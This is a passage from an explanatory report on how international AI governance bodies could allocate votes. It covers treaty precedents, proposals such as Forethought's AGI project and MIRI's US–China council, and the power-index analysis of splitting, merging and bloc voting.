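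Rich countries used most of these chemicals at the time, so they could block any change. In London in 1990, the parties agreed an amendment that replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest, in addition to the overall two-thirds majority. Neither group could now impose a tighter limit on the other. The same meeting created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had asked for money, and trade restrictions gave them another reason to join, so the new voting rule does not fully explain why they joined.

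The consumption test would also have gradually removed rich countries' blocking power. They agreed to stop using the main chemicals about a decade before developing countries had to, so their share of consumption would have fallen towards zero. Votes based on current compute would have the same flaw. Separate majorities avoid this because a state stays in its group however much it consumes.

Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally set out to control. They have repeatedly tightened the limits by consensus and have never used the voting rule to do so.

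Weights can also determine when a treaty takes effect. A state that accepts costly limits doesn't want to be bound by them while its main competitors aren't, and a threshold for entry into force protects it from that. The table compares the Montreal Protocol with two climate treaties.

| Treaty | States that had to ratify | Share they had to represent | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
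| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 | Two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986 | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 7 years and 2 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | Under 11 months |

Kyoto's delay shows how such a threshold can let one state block a treaty. The United States, with 36 per cent of the relevant emissions, refused to ratify. The treaty then needed Russia, with 17 per cent, because the remaining countries had only about 47 per cent. Russia took until late 2004 to decide. The Paris Agreement based its threshold on the whole world's emissions, and China and the United States ratified together in September 2016, supplying 38 of the 55 percentage points needed. The agreement also let each government set its own target, which made ratifying much less demanding.

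A threshold of this kind applies only once. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and the treaty has remained in force for the other parties.

Suppose an AI treaty took effect only when its parties hosted a certain share of the world's compute. Early 2025 estimates put 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, so any threshold above 25 per cent would require American ratification, and any threshold above 85 per cent would require ratification by both states. Drafters might want to require both, but that would give each state a veto over whether the treaty took effect, before any voting rule inside it applied.

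### Settling before the vote

Members of these organisations seldom vote formally. The IMF's Executive Board, which runs its daily business, usually decides by consensus, and Intelsat's early committee took most of its decisions unanimously. The weights still influence decisions. Blake and Payton point out that consensus at the IMF means directors with enough votes to win already support the proposal. At the Inter-American Development Bank, members have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the votes to pass. Payton had earlier described this as bargaining in "the shadow of the vote".

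Weighted voting can give governments leverage that does not appear in the record of the final decision, as it did with the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other tools. Much of their leverage came from the population threshold for passing EU laws, and with one more government they could have blocked the Act. Negotiators softened some of the rules, and in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text.

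Counting votes therefore misses much of what a voting rule does. The rule that applies if talks fail also matters, because a member that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle, whereas a member with a veto can hold out for more. A survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, cited in Forethought's overview, found that delegates considered organisations with consensus rules less effective at solving problems. Intelsat's 60-day clause suggests a compromise, in which members start with a demanding threshold and face an easier one if they fail to agree in time.

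Avoiding votes can also help with compliance. A government that has negotiated concessions and accepted the result has less reason to defy it than one that was outvoted, as Hungary was in 2015. The Montreal Protocol's parties could have outvoted each other but never did, and their compliance record is among the best of any environmental treaty. Money for poorer countries and trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty also contributed, so this record does not prove that separate majorities produce compliance.

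It is harder to judge whether weighted voting persuades states to join, because organisations that never found an acceptable rule don't appear in the data. Weighted votes clearly helped bring the United States into the IMF and Intelsat, but ITER attracted it with a veto on important questions, and the Montreal Protocol with a blocking position based on consumption. Powerful states seem to care more about protection from being outvoted than about weighted votes themselves. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes conclude that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way, which they attribute to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests.

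Powerful states can also escape a voting rule that no longer suits them. In the early 1990s, some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty, objected to new commitments that the largest traders wanted. The largest traders withdrew from the old treaty and signed a new one that created the World Trade Organization. The other members had to accept the new treaty in full or lose their trading rights with the biggest markets, and nearly all of them accepted. The United States could try the same with an AI body because, unlike a small state such as Barbados, it could offer access to chips and models to whoever followed it.

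## Which voting rules have AI bodies adopted or been offered?

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, has members and a founding agreement. Its possible rivals have only been proposed by researchers. In one proposal, the United States would hold most of the votes, and in another, the United States and China would run a council together.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

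The 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July 2026 included Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). They included Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Dominica, a Caribbean island state with about 70,000 people.

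The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, Xinhua reported from a foreign ministry briefing. China's legislature had approved the agreement on 6 November, the first member's legislature to do so. Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China was then still working to get the organisation running.

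Little has been published about how the members will make decisions. Xinhua reported in July that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedure and membership, but did not describe any of them. The official account of the ceremony, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls the organisation independent but does not mention voting or funding. So it remains unclear whether every member has one vote, what majority a decision needs, whether China has a reserved seat on any governing body, and who will fund the organisation.

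Xinhua reported in July that the organisation's members are to respect sovereign equality and work through consultation, which points towards equal votes or consensus. It also reported that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, which suggests that the organisation will make few binding rules, if any.

China has evidently been willing to use quite different voting rules in other organisations, which is a reason not to read too much into the first clue. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping, decides by consensus. China also helped to create two development banks while IMF reform was stalled. The New Development Bank gave its five founders equal votes. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China contributed far more capital than any other member and holds about 26 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions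 there need 75 per cent, so China can veto them.

China's share of the votes among these 38 members would depend heavily on the voting rule. With equal votes, China would have 2.6 per cent, and any 13 members could block a decision that needed two thirds. With votes by population, China could probably block such a decision alone. It has about half the population of the 22 founding members named in reports, and adding the other 16 would bring its share below half but probably not below a third. If votes followed compute, the early 2025 estimates would give China at least three quarters of them, because it hosted about 15 per cent of the world's large AI systems and all countries outside the United States, China and the EU together hosted about 5 per cent.

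China would therefore give up a lot of formal power by accepting equal votes, but it could then present the organisation as a partnership rather than a Chinese institution. The loss would matter little to China if the organisation can't restrict Chinese developers. For a small member, that limit is the main weakness, because a vote equal to China's gives it little influence over frontier AI if the organisation has no authority there. China could also gain influence in other ways if it supplied most of the money and staff.

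A defender could reply that most of the founding members want something other than limits on training AI models. The priorities Xinhua lists are training people, joint research, and matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds common technical standards and support for open-source software. Standards affect which suppliers can sell into a market, so equal votes on them could be worth having. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that the organisation isn't a forum for deciding how fast frontier AI should advance.

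### An American majority

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, through a project modelled on the original Intelsat. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would contract the work to one or more companies. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the plan is unusually specific about votes.

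Each government's votes would follow its equity, the share of the project that it owns.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom | 15% together | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it in equal national shares and half by population | Unclear for countries that haven't joined |
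| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Governments only |

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States. The other four founders make equipment, chips or materials that the semiconductor industry needs. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely, and leaves China off because it presumes the United States would refuse. Both could join later.

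Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, however the remaining 48 points were divided. Forethought favors this arrangement because it makes the project acceptable to a country that could otherwise build AGI without partners, and because it allows quick decisions.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix lists what counts as major, including the choice of company, limits on the values that developers give the AI, a model's release date, and amendments to the treaty itself. The list doesn't include starting a new training run. It also doesn't include a pause, even though Forethought's main argument for a monopoly is that it would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments. A separate policy on safe development, which would also need two thirds, might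 cover both. If it didn't, the United States could decide alone whether to pause.

### How the United States could reach two thirds alone

The two-thirds rule seems to guarantee the other founders a say. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67 points, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight have equal shares, each holds just under 1.9 points, and losing any one of them would leave the group with about 65, too few to meet the two-thirds rule.

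But the 14⅔ points the United States needs to pass a major decision don't have to come from founders. If a wealthy outside government bought 15 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could pass such a decision with that government's support and none from the eight founders.

The second weak point concerns shares without votes. Companies may buy equity but can't vote with it, and the draft treaty sets the threshold as two thirds of the "vote share". The natural reading is that only voting shares count. Every point that a company buys then shrinks the total, and the American part of it grows. If *x* points carry no vote, the United States has

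52 / (100 − *x*)

of the votes. This equals two thirds when *x* is 22, and the remaining 78 points include 52 American ones.

The project would sell the 23 points to companies in stages. Only 77 points would exist before the first sale, so the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the votes.

It is also doubtful whether the 10 points for countries in good standing would carry votes. The proposal gives equity to countries that stay outside the project, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If none of those countries joined, the American position would be even stronger.

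| Equity that carries no vote | Points | United States' share of votes | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Countries in good standing, and 12 points held by companies | 22 | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| All 23 points for sale, unsold or held by companies | 23 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Both groups in full | 33 | 77.6% | 100% |

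These cases are plausible. Forethought wants companies to invest because the project will need a lot of capital, and suggests that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much at a uniform price, 22 points would cost $220 billion, which few governments would spend on a minority share. An American administration would also have reason to prefer corporate buyers to foreign governments, since each sale to a company would raise the American share of the votes at no cost.

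### The missing safeguard

Major decisions would therefore depend mainly on the founders' consent. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need to persuade five of the other eight. Any four founders could block a decision, including the four intelligence allies or the four countries in the chip supply chain. The United States would keep its own veto, because all the other members together would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes if all the equity carried votes, and less if some of it didn't.

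This condition counts each founder equally, so no sale of equity can weaken it. But it appears only in the main proposal. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions and doesn't mention the founders' separate consent. Under that text, a United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could choose the company, set the AI's values, release the model and amend the treaty against the wishes of every other member.

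The omission may be an oversight, and adding one sentence would fix it. That sentence would also have to require the founders' consent for any change to the rule on founders' consent.

Drafters might instead fix the threshold at 66⅔ of the original 100 points, whether or not all the points carry votes. That would stop the United States from winning a vote alone, but the headcount seems the better safeguard because a fixed threshold could make the project unworkable. If 33 points carried no vote, a decision would need almost all of the remaining 67, and each of the eight founders would have a veto if their shares were equal.

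Forethought also proposes physical protections. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches to shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give every founder part of the key. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

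These measures matter because a vote can't stop a government from seizing a data centre on its own territory. They would do more for New Zealand than its votes would. But they might go too far, since a switch that any one leader could use alone would give each founder a veto over operations that the voting rules leave to a majority. The proposal doesn't say how many leaders would have to act together to use it.

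### What the population share is worth

Forethought acknowledges the main objection, calling its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people but would start with 67 per cent of the equity.

The equity allocated by population does little to change this. India has almost 18 per cent of the world's people, so it would get about 0.9 of the 5 percentage points, and its equal national share would add less than 0.03. The United States would have about 240 times as much equity per person as India. India would probably have to buy more equity to get a seat on the board of governors, which is open to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, because its free equity falls below that threshold and may not count as investment at all.

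India could also lose its equity and its part in AI-related trade, because the project would decide which countries were in good standing and exclude the rest from both. To qualify, a country would have to verifiably refrain from trying to train a model above a set size without permission, and it could not attack members, for example through their computer networks. These conditions are fairly clear, but the members would judge whether a country had met them, and the United States might have enough votes to decide alone. Pakistan's foreign minister had this sort of arrangement in mind when he warned about gatekeeping.

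Forethought replies that the realistic alternative to its plan may be a single country making all the decisions. It accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and more prone to Security Council deadlock.

This reply is fairly persuasive for the eight junior founders, who would otherwise have no say over American AGI, as long as the treaty includes their right to consent. It is much weaker for India or Nigeria. They would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have very little power to enforce any of this. Population weighting here is a way of dividing 5 per cent of the income, and it would be more honest to call it that than to call it representation.

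The draft also provides for a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated theirs later than planned. But if the United States already controlled AGI, it would have little reason to give up its majority, so junior founders would do better to secure their protections at the start.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that distributes power much more simply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts an Executive Council at the top, with the United States and China as its first two members. The agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use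 them.

The members were chosen to make a limit on training effective. Such a limit would be useless without the two states that host most of the compute, and neither would accept one that the other controlled. Because the two states distrust each other, the drafters worked mostly on verification.

The exact weights would hardly matter in a council of two, because a member with more than half of the votes would decide everything, and if neither had more than half, both would have to agree. Population weights would give China 80 per cent of the votes, and compute weights based on the early 2025 estimates would give the United States more than 80 per cent, so both could plausibly accept only an equal division.

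Suppose a third state joins and the three decide by majority, with one vote each. By the coin-toss measure, the United States would still be decisive half the time, but China and the newcomer could now outvote it. Unanimity would preserve each founder's veto but reduce each member's chance of being decisive to a quarter. The two founders would almost certainly choose unanimity anyway, which is another case where the voting-power index doesn't measure what governments care about.

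Other countries could object to a council of two because the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, and a limit they agreed on could freeze every other country's AI industry at its present level. The agreement would have one advantage over Forethought's plan, which is that it would restrain the two leaders as well, so neither could keep training larger models while denying them to others. India would have no more say than under an American majority, but it would face less risk of falling further behind.

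Deadlock is a more serious problem for the agreement itself. If American inspectors found a secret Chinese data centre, the council could not condemn China without China's consent. The commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to handle complaints under their arms-control agreements had the same limitation, since it took no votes. Each government relied on its own intelligence and on its freedom to withdraw if it decided the other was cheating. That can work between two powers that can both retaliate, but a third country would have no comparable remedy.

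### Partnerships of middle powers

A 2025 blueprint proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong research and industry that trail the United States and China in frontier AI. By pooling their money, researchers and compute, they could build advanced models together and depend less on the two leaders.

Voting weights work much better in a group like this because no member is far larger than the others. For example, six plausible members could have votes in proportion to their populations and decide by simple majority.

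| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf share of power |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 30% |
| Germany | 19% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 17% |
| France | 15% | 17% |
| South Korea | 12% | 10% |
| Canada | 9% | 10% |

Every member has some power, and its share of power is close to its share of the votes. Japan can't decide anything alone and can't block a proposal that the other five support. In Forethought's ordinary decisions, by contrast, eight founders with 15 per cent of the votes have no power. A global body would also include India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Population weighting is easiest to defend among countries of roughly similar size, which limits its use for global rules.

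The partnership's weakness is technical, since its six countries would have only part of the roughly 10 per cent of large AI systems outside the United States and China. A fair constitution would matter little unless the project caught up, but catching up would add another competitor at the frontier, which might make a race more dangerous.

Supporters can answer that the group doesn't need to overtake anyone, because a credible programme of its own would give its members a better fallback in talks with the United States. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke American dominance of the industry, among the threats that could persuade Washington to share control. It thinks the threat might not need to be very credible if the terms sought from the United States were mild.

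### Keeping inspection separate from development

Forethought's project would develop AI and enforce rules on everyone else. In 2025, Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, suggested dividing these tasks. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI. The United States and its allies would develop advanced models in a separate project with private companies. China could then accept inspectors without being subject to an American majority, and the allies could keep their research secret from other members of the agency.

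The IAEA recognises technical strength by reserving seats on its board. All members have one vote each in the general conference, but the 35-country board handles most of the important business. The outgoing board gives 13 of the seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. Each country on the board has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, though the budget needs two thirds. An AI agency could likewise reserve seats for the states with the most compute, without turning a disputed measurement of compute into exact numbers of votes.

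In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. If votes had been weighted by population, the finding would have failed, because China alone has more people than the 19 supporters combined. The result would have depended on China and on India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, which all abstained. An AI agency that weighted votes by population would face the same difficulty whenever its inspectors accused a government with a populous ally.

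An agency's findings also need to have consequences. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. An AI agency with the same procedure could report the United States or China but could not expect the Council to act against either. The allied project could put some pressure on China by withholding chips or models, without a vote in the agency. Nobody would have similar leverage over the United States, which would lead the project.

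## Can delegations gain by merging, splitting or voting as a bloc?

A government that dislikes its share of the votes in an AI body may be able to improve it without renegotiating the weights. It could seek separate seats for parts of its territory, merge its delegation with another, or keep its own seat and join a bloc. Weighting votes by population removes any gain in votes from splitting or merging but does much less to stop blocs.

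### Splitting and merging

Suppose a country of 100 million people splits into four countries of 25 million each.

| Basis for votes | Votes before | Votes of the four together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 4 | Four times as many |
| Square root of population | 10,000 | 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 | Twice as many |
| Population | 100 million | 4 × 25 million = 100 million | None |
| Compute or money paid in | The country's total | The same total | None |

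Under square-root weights, splitting a delegation into *k* equal parts multiplies its total weight by √*k*, while merging delegations lowers their total. If the EU had voted as a single state on Russia's draft in November, the square-root vote against the draft would have dropped from about 152,000 to about 82,000, and the draft would have passed easily.

Rules that combine several counts still reward splitting somewhat. Under a double majority, the four new countries would gain three votes in the count of states and none in the count of population. Under Schwartzberg's average of population, contributions and membership, their combined share of the votes would rise by about half a percentage point.

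Few governments would split up their country to gain votes, but some have sought extra seats. In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for UN membership for all 16 of its republics. It got seats for Ukraine and Belarus in addition to its own, which gave it three votes in the General Assembly until 1991. Hong Kong and Macao are members of the World Trade Organization separately from China. An AI body with equal votes could prevent most such manoeuvres by admitting only UN members, because joining the UN requires a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly.

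Splitting can change voting power even when it leaves the number of votes unchanged. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of three members with two votes each, one of which splits into two members with one vote each. Before the split, the member that splits has a third of the power at any of the thresholds below.

| Threshold, out of 6 votes | Banzhaf share of the two halves together | Shapley–Shubik share of the two halves together |
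|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At a threshold of six, every member has a veto, so the split turns one veto into two. At a threshold of five, all three original members also had a veto, but after the split the other two can pass a proposal with the support of either half. The government that split can then block a proposal only if both halves vote no.

A member that splits in two can at most double its share of power on either index, but splitting can also reduce that share by a much larger factor. In a body of 193 members, a member's share on the Shapley–Shubik index could in the worst case fall to about one ninety-seventh of its original size.

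Aziz and colleagues also prove that finding out whether any split would help is NP-hard, as is finding a profitable merger, which means that no known method does either quickly in every large case. They describe this difficulty as a barrier to manipulation, but it would be a low one in an AI body. The calculation becomes manageable when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, and researchers can already handle a body as large as the IMF, as Petróczy's figures for all 191 members show. A foreign ministry could test only the few splits or mergers that were politically possible.

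### Voting as a bloc

Forming a bloc is much easier than merging, since every government keeps its seat. Suppose three countries have votes in proportion to their populations, 40, 30 and 30, and a proposal needs 51. Any two can pass it, so all three have the same power. If the two smaller countries agree to always vote together, they have 60 votes and decide everything. The largest country can no longer affect any result, even though it has more votes than either of the others.

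The two partners' gain depends on what the body decides. If the winners divide a sum of money, the partners can now keep all of it, whereas three equally powerful countries could each expect a third. If the body votes on a cap on training runs, the partners first have to settle their own position. If the bloc votes yes only when both want to, each partner decides the bloc's vote half the time by the coin-toss measure, which is as often as it was decisive before.

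Felsenthal and Machover (2000) prove in *Annexations and Alliances* that, in general, a bloc of two can never make both members decisive more often. The bloc's probability of being decisive is the sum of the two members' separate probabilities, and no internal rule can divide that sum so that both gain.

Blocs of three or more can benefit all their members. In one of Felsenthal and Machover's examples, six members have one vote each and a proposal needs four. Each member is decisive 5/16 of the time, or about 31 per cent. If three of them form a bloc and settle its position by majority, the bloc is decisive 7/8 of the time. Each partner controls the bloc's vote half the time, so each is decisive 7/16 of the time, or about 44 per cent. Each of the three outsiders drops to 1/8.

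Whether the three partners gain depends on the bloc's internal rule. If they require unanimity before the bloc votes yes, each is decisive only 7/32 of the time, about 22 per cent, and would have done better alone. Under majority rule, however, each partner will be in the minority a quarter of the time, and must then vote in the full body for something it opposes. A government might accept that on a budget line, but probably not on a limit that would close its largest data centre.

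Unequal size can also prevent a bloc from benefiting all its members. Using the weights of the EU Council when it had 15 members, Felsenthal and Machover found that Sweden, Denmark and Finland would all gain from a bloc with majority rule. Sweden's chance of being decisive would rise from 4.8 to 6.1 per cent, and the others' from 3.6 to 6.1. A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have slightly more power than its members had separately, but no internal rule could benefit all three. To gain, Germany would need to control the bloc's vote more than half the time and the Netherlands more than a quarter, and no voting rule for three members allows that while leaving Luxembourg with any say. China or India would face the same problem as Germany in a bloc with small states.

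The two standard indices can give very different results for blocs, as they do for the current EU Council, which uses a double majority. The separate figures in the table are sums of the members' individual shares, which Kovács and colleagues calculated.

| Bloc | Banzhaf, separately | Banzhaf, as a bloc | Shapley–Shubik, separately | Shapley–Shubik, as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 22.3% | 18.4% | 31.7% | 41.1% |
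| The six founding members | 39.7% | 38.0% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia | 14.3% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Six Nordic and Baltic states | 13.4% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 10.7% |

France and Germany don't lose influence by voting as a bloc, although their Banzhaf share falls. The bloc is decisive exactly as often as the two countries were separately, added together. Their share falls because other governments become decisive more often.

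Where votes are weighted by financial contributions, blocs have to contend with the largest contributor. Petróczy cites work by Strand and Rapkin on hypothetical regional blocs in the IMF. In that work, a united Europe could match or surpass the United States, but Asian countries would mostly need a wider Pacific grouping, which the United States would dominate. If votes were weighted by compute, no bloc could outvote a state that hosted three quarters of the total.

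### High thresholds

A bloc looks less attractive when the threshold is close to unanimity. With votes of 40, 30 and 30, a threshold of 71 or more requires all three countries to agree, so each has a veto and a third of the power. If the two smaller countries vote as a bloc, they share one veto, and their combined power falls from two thirds to a half.

A smaller share can again go with more influence. Felsenthal and Machover (2006), in *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances*, consider bodies where every member must agree. With five members, each is decisive one time in 16. If three form a bloc that decides its vote by majority, each of the three is decisive one time in eight, and each outsider one time in four. The body can now act more often, because a member outvoted inside the bloc can no longer block a proposal. The outsiders gain most because they keep their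 own vetoes.

This could appeal to governments that wanted an AI body to act, but a government that joined mainly to keep a veto would be giving up that veto.

### Which blocs last

A bloc that benefits its members can still break up, because the governments it leaves out may respond. Felsenthal and Machover examine a body of nine members with equal votes that decides by simple majority. Without blocs, each member is decisive 27 per cent of the time.

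| Size of the bloc | How often each member is decisive | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | Outsiders form a larger bloc |
| 4 | 35% | The five outsiders form a majority bloc |
| 5 | 37.5% | Stable |
| 6 or 7 | 31% | Five members expel the rest |
| 8 | 27% | Nobody gains, so it does not form |

Among nine voters, a bloc of three offers its members the most power, but the other six can combine and leave it powerless. Blocs of six or seven have members they don't need. Only a bloc of five, a bare majority, is stable. For the 193 members of the UN, with equal votes and a simple majority rule, the same theorem gives 97 as the only stable size.

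Population weighting would make a majority bloc easier to organise. India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia together have just over half of the world's people, so these eight governments could form a majority, which takes 97 governments under equal votes. India's relations with Pakistan and China make this particular bloc very unlikely, but population weighting would not prevent the eight from outvoting all other governments if they agreed.

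Felsenthal and Machover present the theory as a hypothetical in which governments care only about voting power, and it predicts party coalitions badly. They examined 77 governing coalitions in national parliaments. In 51, the largest party could decide everything inside the coalition alone. In another 19, at least one partner lost power by joining or was left with none. Only seven gave every member at least as much power as it would have had without a coalition. The theory might do better for states in an international organisation, because they usually have no need to form coalitions, whereas parties must do so to govern.

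Bloc voting may explain an old puzzle about Luxembourg, whose vote in the early European Economic Community could never change a result. If Luxembourg had informally agreed to vote with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the three had settled their position by majority, it would have been decisive 3/16 of the time, as often as each of its partners. Belgium and the Netherlands would have lost nothing by including Luxembourg, and France, Germany and Italy would also have gained. That such an agreement existed is only a guess.

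### When everyone has to agree

Blocs are dangerous under majority voting because they can take decisions without the other parties' consent. If every party must consent, a bloc cannot do this, and its members may end up worse off than if they had bargained separately. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, described this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977.

Suppose three equal parties can share 90 if they all agree and get nothing otherwise. Each gets 30. If two of them merge and bargain as one, there are now two parties of equal weight, so each gets 45. The merged partners get 22.5 each, and the third party gains the 15 they lost between them.

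Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, show that several different theories of group bargaining lead to the same division. When the fallbacks are zero, as here, the formula is

member's payoff = total ÷ (number of groups × members in its own group)

which gives 90 ÷ (2 × 2) = 22.5 for each partner and 90 ÷ (2 × 1) = 45 for the party outside. The same logic rewards splitting. If one of the original three parties split in two and each half counted fully, four parties would get 22.5 each, and the two halves would have 45 between them.

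The paradox depends on how much weight a merged group has. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) describe a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to *c*^α, where *c* is the number of members and α is a constant of zero or more. Three values of α correspond to familiar ways of counting.

| Weight of the merged pair | α | Each partner gets | The third party gets |
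|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as one party | 0 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Square root of its size | 1/2 | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| The sum of its members' weights | 1 | 30 | 30 |

If weights add up when parties merge, as population weights do, the pair has twice the weight of the third party and gets 60, so nobody gains or loses. This is true when parties bargain by consent, but not when they decide by majority vote. Votes also add up, yet two members with 30 votes each can merge into a majority of 60 and take control from a third with 40.

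Even when decisions require consent, merging is neutral only if the procedure preserves the merged group's weight. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) focuses on who makes proposals. When two parties merge, they usually get one chance to propose instead of two. In the paper's three-player example, two players with imperfect information about each other can expect about 1.135 each if they bargain alone. As a group, they get 1.125 each if every group is equally likely to propose, and 1.167 each if a group's chance of proposing rises with its size. Drafters could therefore protect groups of small states by giving them speaking and drafting time in proportion to their membership.

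The paradox also assumes that a group must behave like one ordinary negotiator. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* describes a case in which one player values every dollar equally and two others value each extra dollar less than the one before. When all three bargain separately, the first gets half the money and the others get a quarter each. If those two merge and send a single representative who shares their preferences, they get only a third between them. But if they first sign a contract on how to divide whatever they win, they can give one partner an incentive to bargain much harder, and together they get two thirds. Regional groups may gain a similar advantage when they send a negotiator with strict instructions that only a new meeting of all the members can change.

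A bloc can gain far more by improving its fallback. Suppose the two partners could earn 50 together without the third party, though neither could earn anything alone. Only 40 of the 90 would be left to bargain over. Even if the pair counted as a single party, it would get its 50 plus half of the 40, for a total of 70, or 35 each. The proposed partnership of bridge powers would have this advantage if it could train a competitive model. A group would not have it if its members could only refuse together what each could already refuse alone.

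A little experimental evidence comes from *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, in which two players could bargain with a third separately or jointly. In theory, the two should have bargained separately, because only one of them stood to gain from bargaining jointly, but many pairs bargained jointly anyway. This did not significantly change their earnings, but the third player earned less. A government outside a bloc may therefore have reason to worry about it even if the bloc's members gain nothing.

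### The Group of 77 and the European Union

The largest bloc at the UN is the Group of 77, which developing countries founded in 1964. It lists 134 members, including China, which considers itself a supporter rather than a member. With one vote per state, the group holds more than two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. Weighting votes by population would raise its share to about 80 per cent, so in theory it could pass any resolution under either system.

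The group rarely votes as one on contested questions. Of the 79 governments that supported Russia's AI draft in November, at least three (Russia, Belarus and Mexico) are outside the group, so at most 76 members, fewer than three in five, voted yes. Paraguay voted no and Zambia abstained. The vote shows that the group can hold two thirds of the seats without delivering two thirds of the votes. It doesn't mean that any member broke a promise, since the group may have had no common position on a Russian text.

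The group has been more effective when it has had a specific demand that required little of its own members. Even then, a bloc that wins an agreement with its votes can't make the losing side pay for it. At the climate talks in Egypt in 2022, the group held together behind a fund for climate damage in poorer countries, which rich governments had resisted for many years. The EU's offer to support a fund only for the most vulnerable countries, with a wider range of donors, could have divided the group. Governments agreed to create a fund, but initial pledges came to only around $700 million, a tiny fraction of most estimates of the damage. Similarly, in 1974 the group won Assembly resolutions for a "New International Economic Order", but rich countries did little to carry them out.

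The EU's members coordinate much more closely. They meet frequently in New York to agree positions, and they vote alike on most resolutions. They divide most often over the Middle East and nuclear weapons. In October 2023, eight of the 27 members voted for a resolution calling for a humanitarian truce in Gaza, four voted against it and 15 abstained. The EU has institutions, money and a habit of compromise that the Group of 77 lacks, but its members still split when their governments feel strongly about an issue.

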